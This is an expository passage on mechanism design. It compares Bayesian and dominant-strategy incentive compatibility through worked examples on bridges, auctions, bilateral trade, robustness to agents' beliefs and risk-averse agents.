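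Suppose a member would personally gain 2 more from option A than from B, but gives A a 40 percent chance of success and B a 70 percent chance. Each member will receive 10 after a success and pay 10 after a failure. The expected reward is −2 for A and 4 for B. This difference of 6 outweighs the private gain of 2 from A, so the member now prefers B by 4 and reports this. Without the reward, the report would reflect only the member's private interest and not their belief about which option is more likely to succeed.

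In the full mechanism, honesty is a dominant strategy for members whose interests and beliefs favour the same option, when their payoffs are averaged over whether the decision succeeds. Members whose interests and beliefs conflict have a weaker guarantee. Each has a known strategy, based on their own preferences and beliefs, and can't gain by departing from it in favour of the option they think is less likely to succeed. If the budget per member is large enough, the council chooses the option supported by a weighted average of its members' beliefs. The required budget falls as those beliefs converge.

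These guarantees rely on Braz and colleagues' assumption that public discussion before the vote has already brought out everything that would change another member's mind, which removes the main difficulty of dispersed evidence. They contrast this with an auction of mineral rights, in which bidders would revise their values if they saw each other's geological data. If council members kept such evidence to themselves, they would face the jurors' problem. A report changes the decision only when the other reports nearly balance, and a member who took this into account might no longer believe what their own evidence suggested.

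## How much the weaker requirement gains

Designers who require dominant strategies instead of Bayesian incentive compatibility seem to lose some options, including balanced budgets, more trade and better ways to divide goods, but they may find another decision rule that serves everyone just as well as the one they gave up. Manelli and Vincent proved in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* that this is always possible in auctions of a single item with independent private values. For any Bayesian auction, some dominant-strategy auction gives each bidder, at each possible value, the same average chance of winning and the same average payment.

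Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extended the result to other group decisions. They assume that each agent's type is a single number, independent of the other agents' types, and that an agent's value for an option is a fixed amount plus a fixed multiple of their own type. Any Bayesian mechanism then has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives every type the same expected utility and the group the same expected surplus.

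The two mechanisms may make different decisions in individual cases. In 1992, Mookherjee and Reichelstein asked when a designer could keep every decision the same and change only the payments. This is generally possible only if the original rule responds to each agent's report in the right direction in every case.

### A bridge between two villages

Suppose a council is deciding whether to build a footbridge between two villages. The bridge is worth either 4 or 8 to each village, with equal probability, and each village knows only its own value. The council wants to avoid disputes, so it never builds if the villages' reports differ. If both report a low value, it tosses a coin to decide, and if both report a high value, it always builds.

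On average, a village gets the bridge half the time if it reports high and a quarter of the time if it reports low. The council charges 2.5 for a high report and 1 for a low one. A high-value village then expects 8 × 0.5 − 2.5 = 1.5 from honesty and 8 × 0.25 − 1 = 1 from lying. A low-value village expects 0 from honesty and −0.5 from lying. The mechanism is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible.

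Under this rule, no payments could make honesty a dominant strategy. If the other village reports low, reporting high instead of low reduces the chance of a bridge from one half to zero. A high-value village would need at least 4 in compensation to report high, but a low-value village would lie for anything above 2.

The council can solve the problem by moving probability between cases. If it adds x to the chance of building when the reports differ, and subtracts x when they agree, each village's average chances stay the same. Gershkov and colleagues' method is to choose the x that minimises the sum of the squared probabilities,

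(0.5 − x)² + 2x² + (1 − x)²,

which is smallest at x = 0.375.

| Reports (village 1, village 2) | Original chance of a bridge | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Low, high | 0 | 0.375 |
| High, low | 0 | 0.375 |
| High, high | 1 | 0.625 |

A high report now raises the chance of a bridge by 0.25 whatever the other village reports. That increase is worth 1 to a low-value village and 2 to a high-value one. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy if a high report costs between 1 and 2 more than a low one, again whatever the other village reports. The payments below use a difference of 1.5.

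| A village's report | Payment if the other reports low | Payment if the other reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| High | 2 | 3 |

Either type now does 0.5 better by reporting honestly than by lying, whatever the other village reports. The average payments are still 1 and 2.5, so each type's expected utility is the same as before. The bridge's total expected value to the two villages is still 5, because each village's expected benefit depends only on its own value and its average chance of getting the bridge.

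The new payments also make it safer to take part. A low-value village used to pay 1 and receive nothing whenever the other village reported high. Now it breaks even on average over the lottery, whatever the other village reports. More generally, if joining the original mechanism left no type worse off on average, joining Gershkov and colleagues' counterpart leaves no honest agent worse off, whatever the others report.

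Minimising the sum of squares rules out any case in which raising one agent's report lowers the chance of a bridge. If there were such a case, there would have to be another in which the chance rises, because Bayesian incentive compatibility means that the average chance can't fall. The designer could then reduce the sum of squares by moving the two chances in each case slightly closer together, by amounts that cancel out in the averages. With more options, the designer minimises the squares of the total weight that each agent's type receives across all the options.

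The mathematics comes from a 1991 theorem by Gutmann, Kemperman, Reeds and Shepp that is related to computed tomography. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2011) used it to give a short proof for decisions between two options.

### What the counterpart doesn't preserve

The council wanted to avoid building when the villages disagree, but under the new rule it builds in 37.5 percent of those cases. The equivalence covers the agents' utilities and the total surplus but not the designer's other aims.

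An example from Gershkov and colleagues has the same problem. A regulator awards an innovation to whichever of two firms would save more by using it, but withholds it if the savings differ too much, because the stronger firm might then drive the other out of business. Suppose the savings are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the largest difference allowed is 0.5. A firm with a saving of 0.8 wins if its rival's saving is between 0.3 and 0.8, which happens half the time. In the dominant-strategy counterpart, this firm wins half the time whatever its rival's saving is, so a much weaker rival is no longer protected from being driven out of business.

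A designer may also care which option the group chooses. Suppose the options are a tunnel, a bridge or neither, and an agent's type adds the same amount to the tunnel's value as to the bridge's. The following rule is a special case of another example from Gershkov and colleagues.

| Reports | Tunnel | Bridge | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| One low, one high | 5% | 5% | 10% |
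| Both high | 65% | 5% | 70% |

The chance of getting either crossing averages 30 percent after a low report and 40 percent after a high one, so suitable payments make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible. For honesty to be a dominant strategy with the same averages, the chance when the reports differ would have to be between 30 and 40 percent.

This is possible if only the total matters. But suppose the average chance of each crossing must also stay the same, perhaps because future residents, who have no say in the decision, care which one they inherit. A low report leads to a tunnel only 5 percent of the time on average, so the chance of a tunnel when the reports differ can't exceed 10 percent. A high report leads to a bridge only 5 percent of the time, so the same limit applies to the bridge. Together they can't exceed 20 percent, which is less than the 30 percent needed. Gershkov, Moldovanu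 and Shi used a similar example to argue that Bayesian implementation "should not be so quickly discarded".

The counterpart may also need more randomness than the original. The council tossed a coin in only one of the four cases, but the new rule uses a lottery in all of them. Yang and Yang (2025), in *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, prove that with two agents, two options and continuously distributed types, a dominant-strategy counterpart must use a lottery if its decisions differ from the original mechanism's. Some common goals don't require a lottery. Yang and Yang show that when two bidders with independent values compete for one item, some revenue-maximising auction is deterministic and makes honesty a dominant strategy.

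### Using other people's types instead of a coin

Designers have good reason to avoid lotteries because it is hard to check that a single draw was fair. *Equivalence of Stochastic and Deterministic Mechanisms* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2019) proves that they can do so when honesty only has to be optimal on average, provided that there are at least two agents, their types are independent, and no single type has a positive probability. Under these conditions, any Bayesian mechanism has a deterministic Bayesian counterpart with the same expected utilities, the same expected surplus and the same average chance of each option. Unlike the equivalence with dominant strategies, this result also covers multidimensional types and many kinds of interdependent values.

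Li (2017), in *Essays on Mechanism Design*, illustrates the idea with two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If one value is above 1/2 and the other below, the bidder with the higher value wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. To remove the coin toss, the designer divides each half of the range into two quarters. When both values are in the same half, bidder 1 wins if they are also in the same quarter, and bidder 2 wins if they are not. Each bidder still expects to win half of these contests, because the other's value is equally likely to be in either quarter. The payments can stay the same.

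The rule now uses the other bidder's value in place of the coin toss, but a bidder who knows that value can exploit the rule. Suppose bidder 1's value is 0.9 and bidder 2's is 0.6. Bidder 1 loses by reporting 0.9 and could win by reporting 0.6. With suitable payments, the original coin-toss rule would have made honesty a dominant strategy.

A seller who faces a single buyer can't use this method, because there is no other buyer whose type could replace the coin. Li cites several studies in which a seller of several products earns more from a single buyer by offering lotteries. The theorem doesn't address how hard the deterministic mechanism is to compute, so it doesn't contradict the computational advantages of lotteries in large auctions.

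### Budgets that must balance every time

Gershkov and colleagues' counterpart keeps the average payments the same, but the payments may no longer sum to zero in every case. For example, if the two farmers deciding whether to drain a field have values uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, VCG charges collect about 0.185 from them on average. An outsider could return half of this amount to each farmer whatever they report. Honesty would still be a dominant strategy, and the farmers would expect the same utility as under the expected externality mechanism. Unlike that mechanism, however, this arrangement needs an outsider, who would lose 0.185 whenever neither farmer changed the decision and could gain up to 0.815 when one of them did.

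The same is true of the buyer and seller whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. They could trade whenever the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least 1/4, with the buyer paying s + 1/4 and the seller receiving b − 1/4. Neither can influence their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy. An outsider covers the difference, b − s − 1/2, which averages zero. This mechanism achieves 84 percent of the possible gains, the same as the best Bayesian one. The Bayesian mechanism's advantage over a fixed price, which achieves 75 percent, therefore exists only because payments must balance in every trade.

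This gain is real for a group with no bank or government to absorb the imbalances. The equivalence also depends on adjustable payments, so it is no reason to doubt the benefits of averaging when people divide goods without money.

### When one number can't describe a type

The equivalence can also fail when types have several dimensions. In an example from Gershkov and colleagues, a seller has two identical units and must sell both. Each of two bidders values the first and second units at (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3), with equal probability. The best Bayesian auction earns about 4.24 on average, and the best dominant-strategy auction about 4.22.

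Suppose the rival has the lowest values, 1 and 1. In the Bayesian auction, a bidder then wins both units half the time by reporting 1 and 1, but only 45 percent of the time by reporting 2 and 1, and otherwise gets nothing. A bidder with values of 2 and 1 loses 0.15 from this drop of 5 percentage points and would need at least that much compensation to report honestly. A bidder with values of 1 and 1 would lose only 0.10, so compensation of 0.15 would tempt that bidder to lie. Averaging over the rival's types removes this conflict.

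The same example shows that equivalence can fail with non-linear utilities. Each bidder's type could be a single number, 1, 2 or 5, that gives their value for one unit. Their values for both units would then be 2, 3 and 8 respectively, which don't lie on a straight line when plotted against the types.

In *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, Whitmeyer (2026) identifies exactly which utility functions guarantee equivalence for every number of agents, set of options and independent prior. They are the ones for which a single number captures all the differences between types that affect how they compare outcomes. This holds, for example, if people differ only in how much they value the time saved by a road. If they also differ in how much they mind the noise, one number is generally not enough, and equivalence fails in some settings. One number is always enough when there are only two types or two possible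 prizes, but almost all utility functions require more than one when there are at least three of each.

In Whitmeyer's counterexample, two agents with opposing interests choose among three options. A Bayesian mechanism achieves an expected surplus of 2/3, whereas dominant-strategy mechanisms that give the agents the same expected utilities achieve at most 5/9. VCG would also achieve 2/3, but it would not give the agents the same expected utilities as the Bayesian mechanism. The agents keep a total of 1/9 in the Bayesian mechanism, so the designer collects 5/9. With a dominant-strategy mechanism that gave them the same utilities, the designer would collect at most 4/9.

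When values are private, VCG chooses the option with the highest total value, however complicated the types are. A designer who cares only about that total, and has enough money and computing power, therefore gains nothing from the weaker requirement. It may help with other goals, such as raising revenue or balancing the budget.

### A better decision when values are interdependent

With interdependent values, Bayesian mechanisms can also produce better decisions than ex post incentive compatible ones. Ex post incentive compatibility is the natural comparison here because making honesty a dominant strategy is usually impossible.

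Gershkov and colleagues adapt an example from Maskin in which two bidders each have a signal of 1 or 10, with equal probability. The item is worth a bidder's own signal plus twice the other's, so it should go to the bidder with the lower signal, which would give an average surplus of 18.75. But a bidder's chance of winning would then fall as their signal rose, which even Bayesian incentive compatibility rules out.

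The best Bayesian rule keeps the item when both signals are 1, since it is then worth only 3. Bidders with a signal of 1 never win in that case, which allows the rule to favour them when the other signal is 10, where they win three quarters of the time. If both signals are 10, each bidder wins half the time. Overall, a bidder with either signal wins 3/8 of the time, and the average surplus is 16.875.

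This rule isn't ex post incentive compatible, because a bidder who knew that the other signal was 10 would be more likely to win by reporting 1 than by reporting 10. The best ex post rule gives the item to a bidder chosen at random, which yields an average surplus of 16.5.

Equivalence can fail even if each bidder's own signal matters more to them than the other bidder's does. But in that case, a designer who only wants an efficient allocation can use the generalised VCG mechanism and gains nothing from the weaker requirement.

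### Revenue and what the seller knows

Crémer and McLean's side bets produce the largest gains in revenue, but they require the seller to know how bidders' values are correlated. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who know much less and want the highest revenue they can guarantee.

Suppose a seller knows only that the bidders' second-highest value averages 10. A second-price auction earns 10 on average under every distribution with that average. Bachrach and colleagues find one such distribution under which even the best Bayesian auction, designed by someone who knows the distribution, earns only 10, so no auction can guarantee more. If the seller instead knows only the average of the highest value, the best guarantee comes from a second-price auction with a randomly chosen minimum price.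 Both results hold even if the values may be correlated in ways the seller doesn't know.

But a seller doesn't always need to know bidders' beliefs to profit from them. Li describes an auction in which bidder 1 values the item at 20 or 40 and bidder 2 values it at 10 or 30. A bidder with a high value must give up an opportunity worth 5 to take part. When both values are high, the best dominant-strategy auction sells the item to bidder 1 for 35 and pays bidder 2 the 5 they gave up. It must then also pay bidder 2 5 when bidder 2's value is low and bidder 1's is high, because bidder 2 would otherwise claim to have a high value.

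The seller can do better by letting a low-value bidder 2 choose between taking nothing and accepting the terms meant for a high-value bidder. Under those terms, bidder 2 buys the item for 25 if bidder 1's value is low and receives 5 if it is high. A low-value bidder 2 who accepts loses 15 in the first case and gains 5 in the second, so accepting is worthwhile only if they think bidder 1 has less than a 25 percent chance of having a low value.

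| Seller's revenue when bidder 2's value is low | Bidder 1's value is low | Bidder 1's value is high |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy auction | 20 | 15 |
| New auction, bidder 2 takes nothing | 20 | 20 |
| New auction, bidder 2 accepts the terms | 25 | 30 |

The seller never earns less than before, whatever bidder 2 believes. If there is a 3/8 chance that both values are low, a 3/8 chance that both are high, and a 1/8 chance of each mixed case, her average revenue rises from 23.75 to at least 24.375.

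## The case for honesty that does not depend on beliefs

When a mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy, agents don't have to guess what the others will report, or even whether the others are rational, and the designer doesn't have to know what anyone believes. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) mention another possible attraction, that the results depend less on how clever the agents are.

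The Bayesian approach assumes that the designer can't observe preferences but knows exactly what each type believes about the others. Li finds this odd, because beliefs seem at least as hard to observe as preferences. Ollár and Penta trace much of the recent work on the problem to Robert Wilson, who called in 1987 for a "repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions".

Dominance also removes one reason to spy on other agents, since nothing an agent learns about their reports can make a lie profitable. But agents who are unsure of their own preferences may still want to spy. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20 to a bidder in a second-price auction, and finding out costs 3. If the highest rival bid is 10, finding out is worthwhile because the expected gain is 5. If the highest rival bid is 19, the expected gain is only 0.5, so finding out isn't worthwhile. *Information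 About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* cites a result of Gleyze and Pernoud that most mechanisms give agents a reason to learn about one another in this situation.

### A farmer with different odds

The payments that balanced the two farmers' budget show how honesty can depend on beliefs. Each farmer values draining the field at 2 or −1, and the designer calculated the payments for even odds. A farmer with a value of 2 gets 2.5 from an honest report, whatever the other farmer reports. A report of −1 gives this farmer 3 if the other reports 2, and 1 if the other reports −1. If the farmer thinks the other will report 2 with probability q, lying is worth

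3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is more than 2.5 when q is above 3/4.

A designer who knew q could adjust the payments. If the designer calculates them for a probability of p instead of 1/2, this farmer's average gain from honesty is 1 + p − 2q. This is never negative when p equals q, so the farmer can gain from lying only if the designer's probability differs from the farmer's.

The damage can be small. Suppose each farmer has a value of 2 with probability 0.9 and both know this, but the payments are still based on even odds. In the symmetric equilibrium, farmers with a value of 2 lie one time in six, so each farmer reports 2 with probability 3/4. The farmers then miss some worthwhile projects and lose about 3.5 percent of the value they could have had.

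There is no such margin for error when values can be anywhere between −1 and 2. Suppose the designer assumes that all these values are equally likely, so the probability of a value between −1 and 1 is two thirds. One farmer thinks this probability is 80 percent, but agrees that values within that range are equally likely. A slightly higher report matters only if it changes the decision, and this farmer considers such cases 20 percent more likely than the designer assumed when setting the payments. The farmer's best report is therefore 1.2 times their true value, up to a report of 1, so a farmer with a value of 0.5 reports 0.6. Any smaller disagreement about the odds would still make the farmer lie, but by less.

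### Honesty under every prior

An agent can expect to gain from lying without being certain of the others' reports. Suppose a lie gains g in one realisation and loses at most L in any other. The lie raises the expected payoff of any agent who gives the first realisation a probability above L/(g + L). For the farmer with a value of 2, g is 0.5 and L is 1.5, so the threshold is again 3/4.

With private values, honesty is optimal under every prior only if it is a dominant strategy. *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (Ledyard, 1978) established this at a time when several theorems suggested that almost no mechanism for group decisions could combine honesty with efficiency. A designer can use agents' uncertainty about one another to avoid the limits in those theorems only if the designer can rule out some priors.

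If the goal allows only one outcome for each list of types, the designer must choose that outcome whatever the agents believe. Bergemann and Morris showed that adjusting the mechanism to agents' reported beliefs doesn't help in this case. An agent who is certain of the others' types faces the same outcomes as one who is unsure, so honesty has to be optimal for every list of types.

This theorem is about whether a designer can reach a particular goal. A seller who wants to maximize revenue has no fixed outcome in mind and might earn more by letting the outcome depend on bidders' beliefs.

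### The worst case for a seller

Chung and Ely (2007), in *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, looked for a reason to use a dominant-strategy auction when the seller can estimate the distribution of bidders' values but knows nothing about their beliefs. The seller judges each mechanism by the lowest average revenue it could earn under any beliefs. If the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, a dominant-strategy auction makes this lowest average as high as possible, even compared with mechanisms that ask bidders for everything they believe about one another.

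In the side-bet example, two bidders each value an item at 10 or 25, and their values match 80 percent of the time. The second-price auction earns 16 on average. The seller can raise this to 17.5 by charging a bidder who reports 25 a price of 17.5 instead of 10 when the other reports 10. Honesty is still a dominant strategy, because a false report of 10 would win only half the time. A bidder with a value of 25 now expects to gain 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5.

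If bidders knew how their values were correlated, the seller could collect this 1.5 with a side bet and earn the full 19. Suppose instead that bidders with a value of 10 think the other bidder is equally likely to have either value, while those with a value of 25 still think there is an 80 percent chance that the other's value is also 25. The seller needs a bet on which the first group expects to break even and the second expects to lose 1.5. She can charge each bidder 2.5 if the other reports 25 and pay them 2.5 if the other reports 10.

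| Bidder's value | Cost of the bet, as the bidder sees it | Seller's expected gain, by her own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0 | 0.2 × 2.5 − 0.8 × 2.5 = −1.5 |
| 25 | 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 | 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 |

The two values are equally likely, so the bet earns her nothing on average. No other mechanism would earn more than 17.5 under these beliefs. In Li's general recipe for such beliefs, a bidder with value v believes what the seller would believe if she knew only that the bidder's value was at least v.

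*Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (Chen and Li, 2018) extends the argument to other problems in which each type is tempted by the same lie, whatever the decision rule and the other agents' reports. In a single-item auction, the lie is to claim the next lower value. Under similar regularity conditions, the result also covers public projects and trade between a known buyer and a known seller.

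It can fail if an agent is tempted sometimes to exaggerate and sometimes to understate. The auction in which high-value bidders give up an outside opportunity is one exception. In another of Li's examples, a broker deals with two traders who each own half a unit of a good, and either may end up buying the other's half. A whole unit is worth 18 or 38 to the first trader and 10 or 30 to the second. Both values are low with probability 3/8, both are high with probability 3/8, and each case with one high and one low value has probability 1/8.

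The broker's best dominant-strategy mechanism earns 3 on average. It loses 6 when the first trader's value is high and the second's is low, because the broker then pays the second trader 15 for a half unit that is worth only 5 to them and resells it for 9. At any lower price, the second trader would claim to have a high value.

The broker can earn more by giving a low-value second trader a choice. The trader can sell their half for 5 and break even, or accept the terms meant for a high-value trader. Under those terms, they buy the other half for 15 if the first trader's value is low, and sell their own half for 15 if it is high. They lose 10 in the first case and gain 10 in the second, so they accept if they think the first trader's value is more likely to be high. The broker now earns at least 4 in every case, whatever the second trader believes.

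Interdependent values can also create exceptions. Yamashita and Zhu (2022) show in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms* that if one agent's information can reverse the order of another agent's types, some mechanism earns more than every ex post incentive compatible one under any beliefs they allow. For example, a refinery built for heavy oil would value a field more than a refinery built for light oil does if the field contains heavy oil, and less if it contains light oil. Zhu (2018) explains in *Three essays on mechanism design, information design and collective decision-making* that Chung and Ely's result carries over if other agents' information changes how much an agent values the item at each type but not the order of the types.

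Tilman Börgers raises a more general objection in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017). A mechanism can have the best guarantee and still be a poor choice, because another mechanism may never earn less and sometimes earn more. Börgers constructs one by letting agents bet with each other. Suppose one bidder thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a third bidder has a high value, and another thinks the chance is 30 percent. Both would bet 10 on it at even odds and pay the seller 1 each for arranging the bet.

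The objection fails if agents can bet without the seller's help, or if the seller can rule out beliefs that make such bets attractive. Chen and Li treat the worst-case guarantee as a minimum requirement, since for any mechanism without it, some alternative earns more under all beliefs. In *Undominated mechanisms*, Börgers, Li and Wang propose a stricter test, which rejects a mechanism if another does at least as well in every plausible scenario and better in at least one.

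### When the designer knows something about beliefs

Most designers know something, but not everything, about agents' beliefs. Ollár and Penta show how a designer can use this partial knowledge. They start with the payments that would make honesty optimal without any information about beliefs, if any payments could. They then add a term that uses only what the designer knows about beliefs.

For example, suppose a regulator wants a firm that values a licence at v, between 0 and 1, to receive it with probability 1 − v, perhaps because the most profitable firms pollute the most. If the firm reports r, the standard formula pays it r²/2. Its expected utility is then

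v(1 − r) + r²/2 = v − v²/2 + (v − r)²/2,

so honesty is the worst thing the firm can do. No payments that ignore beliefs can fix this, because the rule gives the licence less often to firms that want it more.

Now suppose the regulator knows that a firm with value v expects another firm's value to average v/2, but knows nothing else about its beliefs. Let x be the other firm's report. The regulator can pay the first firm an extra 4rx − r². If the other firm is honest, the first firm expects this to be

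2vr − r² = v² − (v − r)².

Adding this to the first formula gives v + v²/2 − (v − r)²/2, which is highest at r = v. Honesty is now optimal under every belief about the other firm's value that has the right average.

Ollár and Penta prove that payments of this kind can make honesty optimal for any decision rule that meets their technical conditions. The designer must know how an agent's estimate of some average of the others' types changes with the agent's own type, and this estimate must never stay constant over a range of types. The result resembles Crémer and McLean's, but agents usually keep some benefit from their private information. This benefit shrinks as the designer learns more about their beliefs.

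Lopomo and colleagues are more pessimistic about partial knowledge. They find that in many standard problems with continuous types, a mechanism that has to work for even a tiny range of beliefs around a reference belief must be ex post incentive compatible. The example of the farmer who reports 0.6 instead of 0.5 shows why. With only two possible values, honest reporting remains optimal under the same payments for a wide range of beliefs. By the formula from their model of mixed beliefs, this holds as long as the weight on the unknown belief is at most 1/2.

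The two results differ because they make different assumptions about agents with similar types. In the licence example, firms with values of 0.50 and 0.51 can't have the same beliefs, because they expect different averages, and the regulator uses this difference to distinguish them. Lopomo and colleagues allow similar types to share beliefs, so a payment based on beliefs can't separate them. A designer who wants to use partial knowledge therefore needs to know how beliefs change with types, not just roughly what everyone believes.

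### Mechanisms that require only simple beliefs

A designer can limit how much agents have to think about instead of limiting what they might believe. Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if agents can choose well using only their beliefs about the others' preferences, provided they are sure the others are rational. Agents don't need to consider what the others believe about them.

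One example is a price cap, where the designer sets a maximum price, the seller may lower it, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer's decision is easy, and the seller needs only an opinion about what the buyer would pay. Suppose the cap is 0.5, and a seller who values the object at 0.1 thinks the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6. She does best by lowering the price to 0.35, which raises the chance of a sale from 17 percent to 42 percent.

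The price cap never produces less trade than a fixed price at the same level, but it doesn't always produce more. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a seller with value s who knew the distribution would want to charge (1 + s)/2, which is never below 0.5, so a cap of 0.5 works exactly like a fixed price of 0.5. The double auction that achieves 84 percent of the possible gains in that case isn't strategically simple, because a seller has to predict the buyer's offer, which depends on what the buyer expects the seller to ask.

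Börgers and Li prove that the strategically simple mechanisms for bilateral trade are those in which one trader proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses. In voting, strategic simplicity allows more rules than requiring dominant strategies, which leaves only dictatorship if more than two options can win and the rule can't use lotteries. For example, one voter could choose two options from a longer list, and the others could then decide between them by majority vote. Only the first voter needs to think about what the others want.

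### How much a liar has to know

Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, consider agents who lie only when it is safe, meaning that the lie sometimes helps them and never hurts them. Agents can judge whether a lie is safe without using any probabilities. A first-price auction allows safe lies, because a bidder who bids their full value never gains anything, so a lower bid can't hurt and may help.

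The farmers' mechanism passes this test. A farmer who reports −1 instead of 2 is worse off if the other also reports −1, so the lie is safe only for a farmer who knows what the other will report.

Hartman and colleagues measure a mechanism by the smallest number of other agents' reports that an agent must know to lie safely. With n agents, the measure runs from 0, when some lie is safe without knowing any of them, to n, when no lie is ever safe. The farmers' mechanism scores 1 out of a possible 2.

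Suppose a voter in an 11-voter election prefers A to B and B to C, and knows that five others will vote for C and two for B. A can get at most four votes, so the voter can safely switch to B. Switching would be risky for a voter who knew only a couple of ballots.

This helps a designer compare mechanisms in which spying is difficult. But it assumes that agents avoid every lie that could backfire, even one that is very unlikely to. Under this assumption, a farmer who was 99 percent sure that the other would report 2 would still be honest, whereas a farmer who maximised expected utility would lie.

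### Learning what agents believe

A designer who runs the same mechanism many times can estimate the probabilities from past reports. But agents may lie while the designer is still learning, which would distort the estimates.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that pays N people to label images over T rounds. Nobody checks the labels against the truth, so the company can only compare people's reports with one another. It starts out not knowing how accurate anyone is or how their answers are correlated. In each round, it chooses payments that keep honesty optimal for every set of probabilities that still fits the data. Fewer sets fit as the company collects more reports, so it can gradually pay less for honest answers.

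If the others are honest, then with high probability honesty remains optimal throughout. The total overpayment, relative to what a company that knew the probabilities from the start would pay, grows roughly in proportion to N√T, and Han and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better. With 100 times as many rounds, the average overpayment per round falls to about a tenth.

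The guarantee assumes that the probabilities never change and that people care only about their payment in the current round. Someone who planned ahead might lie early to distort the company's estimates and earn more later.

### Other equilibria

Even correct beliefs about other agents' types don't guarantee an honest result, because the agents also have to expect one another to be honest. In an example from *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, a company's board asks two analysts whether demand for a product is high or low, and pays them only if they agree. Their evidence is positively correlated, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if their evidence matches 80 percent of the time, honest analysts are paid 80 percent of the time, and they could be paid every time if both always reported high demand. They could also both report the opposite of what they saw and earn as much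 as they would by being honest.

The board can remove some of these equilibria by letting other people challenge the reports. Suppose it plans to invest if both analysts report high demand and to leave the market if both report low demand. The chief executive wants to invest whatever the demand, and she can ask the board to swap these two decisions. Suppose also that she thinks it more likely that both analysts saw high demand than that both saw low demand. The swap would then make investment less likely if the analysts are honest and more likely if they are reversing their reports, so she asks for it only if they are reversing them.

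If she considered the two cases equally likely, she would have no reason to ask for the swap. So the board benefits if she has some information about what the analysts saw, but this information can also give agents new reasons to lie. The paper avoids this problem by giving extra information only to agents for whom honesty is already a dominant strategy.

Payments can also remove bad equilibria, as Whitmeyer shows in a November 2026 paper on the revelation principle. Suppose two agents each have one of two equally likely types, drawn independently. The designer adds a bet in which agent 2 pays agent 1 k if their reports match, and agent 1 pays agent 2 k if they differ. When both are honest, each report occurs half the time, so the bet is worth nothing on average and doesn't affect incentives. If either agent favoured one report, the other could exploit this, so when k is large, each agent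 makes each report about half the time in any equilibrium. With private values, an agent who faces those frequencies has the same incentives as one who faces honest reports, and so gains nothing by lying.

This solution makes the mechanism more dependent on the prior. If agent 2's types actually occur 60 and 40 percent of the time, one of agent 1's reports earns 0.4k more from the bet than the other, whatever agent 1's type. A bet large enough to remove the bad equilibria could then remove the honest one as well.

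Dominant-strategy mechanisms can have other equilibria too. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 10 and 7. If the bidder with the lower value bids 20 and the other bids 0, neither can gain by changing their bid, although the item goes to the bidder who values it less. Agents may even prefer a dishonest equilibrium. In an example from Repullo (1985), both agents get 4 in such an equilibrium and only 2 when they play their dominant strategies.

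However, agents in these equilibria can switch to honesty without risk. The first bidder could bid 10 instead of 0, lose nothing, and win if the second bidder ever bid less than 10. By contrast, an analyst who switched to honesty while the other analyst always reported high demand would lose the payment whenever they saw low demand.

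## Risk attitudes and how people behave

Agents with correct beliefs may still have a reason to lie if honesty is risky. Honesty maximizes an agent's average payoff in a mechanism that is truthful in expectation, but many people would accept a lower average to avoid a gamble. Economists call such people risk averse and model them with a concave utility for money, so each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before.

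In the lottery from earlier, an agent who reports r wins an item with probability r and pays r²/2 whether they win or not. An honest agent with a value of 0.8 gains 0.48 when they win, which happens 80 percent of the time, and otherwise loses 0.32. This gamble is worth 0.32 on average. By reporting 1, the agent would win for certain, pay 0.5 and gain 0.3. A risk-neutral agent prefers honesty, but an agent who counts losses twice as heavily as gains values the honest gamble at only

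0.8 × 0.48 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.32 = 0.256,

and does better by lying.

Universally truthful mechanisms avoid this problem, because an agent does at least as well by telling the truth as by lying in every draw. Computer scientists have often given this as a reason to prefer them.

### Insuring honest agents

Dughmi and Peres (2018), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, show that a designer can instead remove the risk by changing only the payments. After the draw, the mechanism charges each agent their reported value for what they received, minus the average gain an honest agent with that value would get. In the example, this average gain is 0.32 for a report of 0.8. The mechanism therefore charges 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 if the agent wins and pays them 0.32 if they lose, so an honest agent gains 0.32 either way.

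The table shows what the agent with a value of 0.8 gets from different reports.

| Report | Chance of winning | Gain if they win | Gain if they lose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.275 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.305 | 0.405 | 0.315 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |

Average payoffs are the same as under the original payments, so every lie still has a lower average payoff than honesty. Most lies now also add risk. By Jensen's inequality, a risk-averse agent never prefers a gamble to receiving its average for certain, so the agent has no reason to lie. The same argument works for any truthful-in-expectation mechanism with payments. Agents don't have to report their risk attitudes, because the same payments work for every concave utility function.

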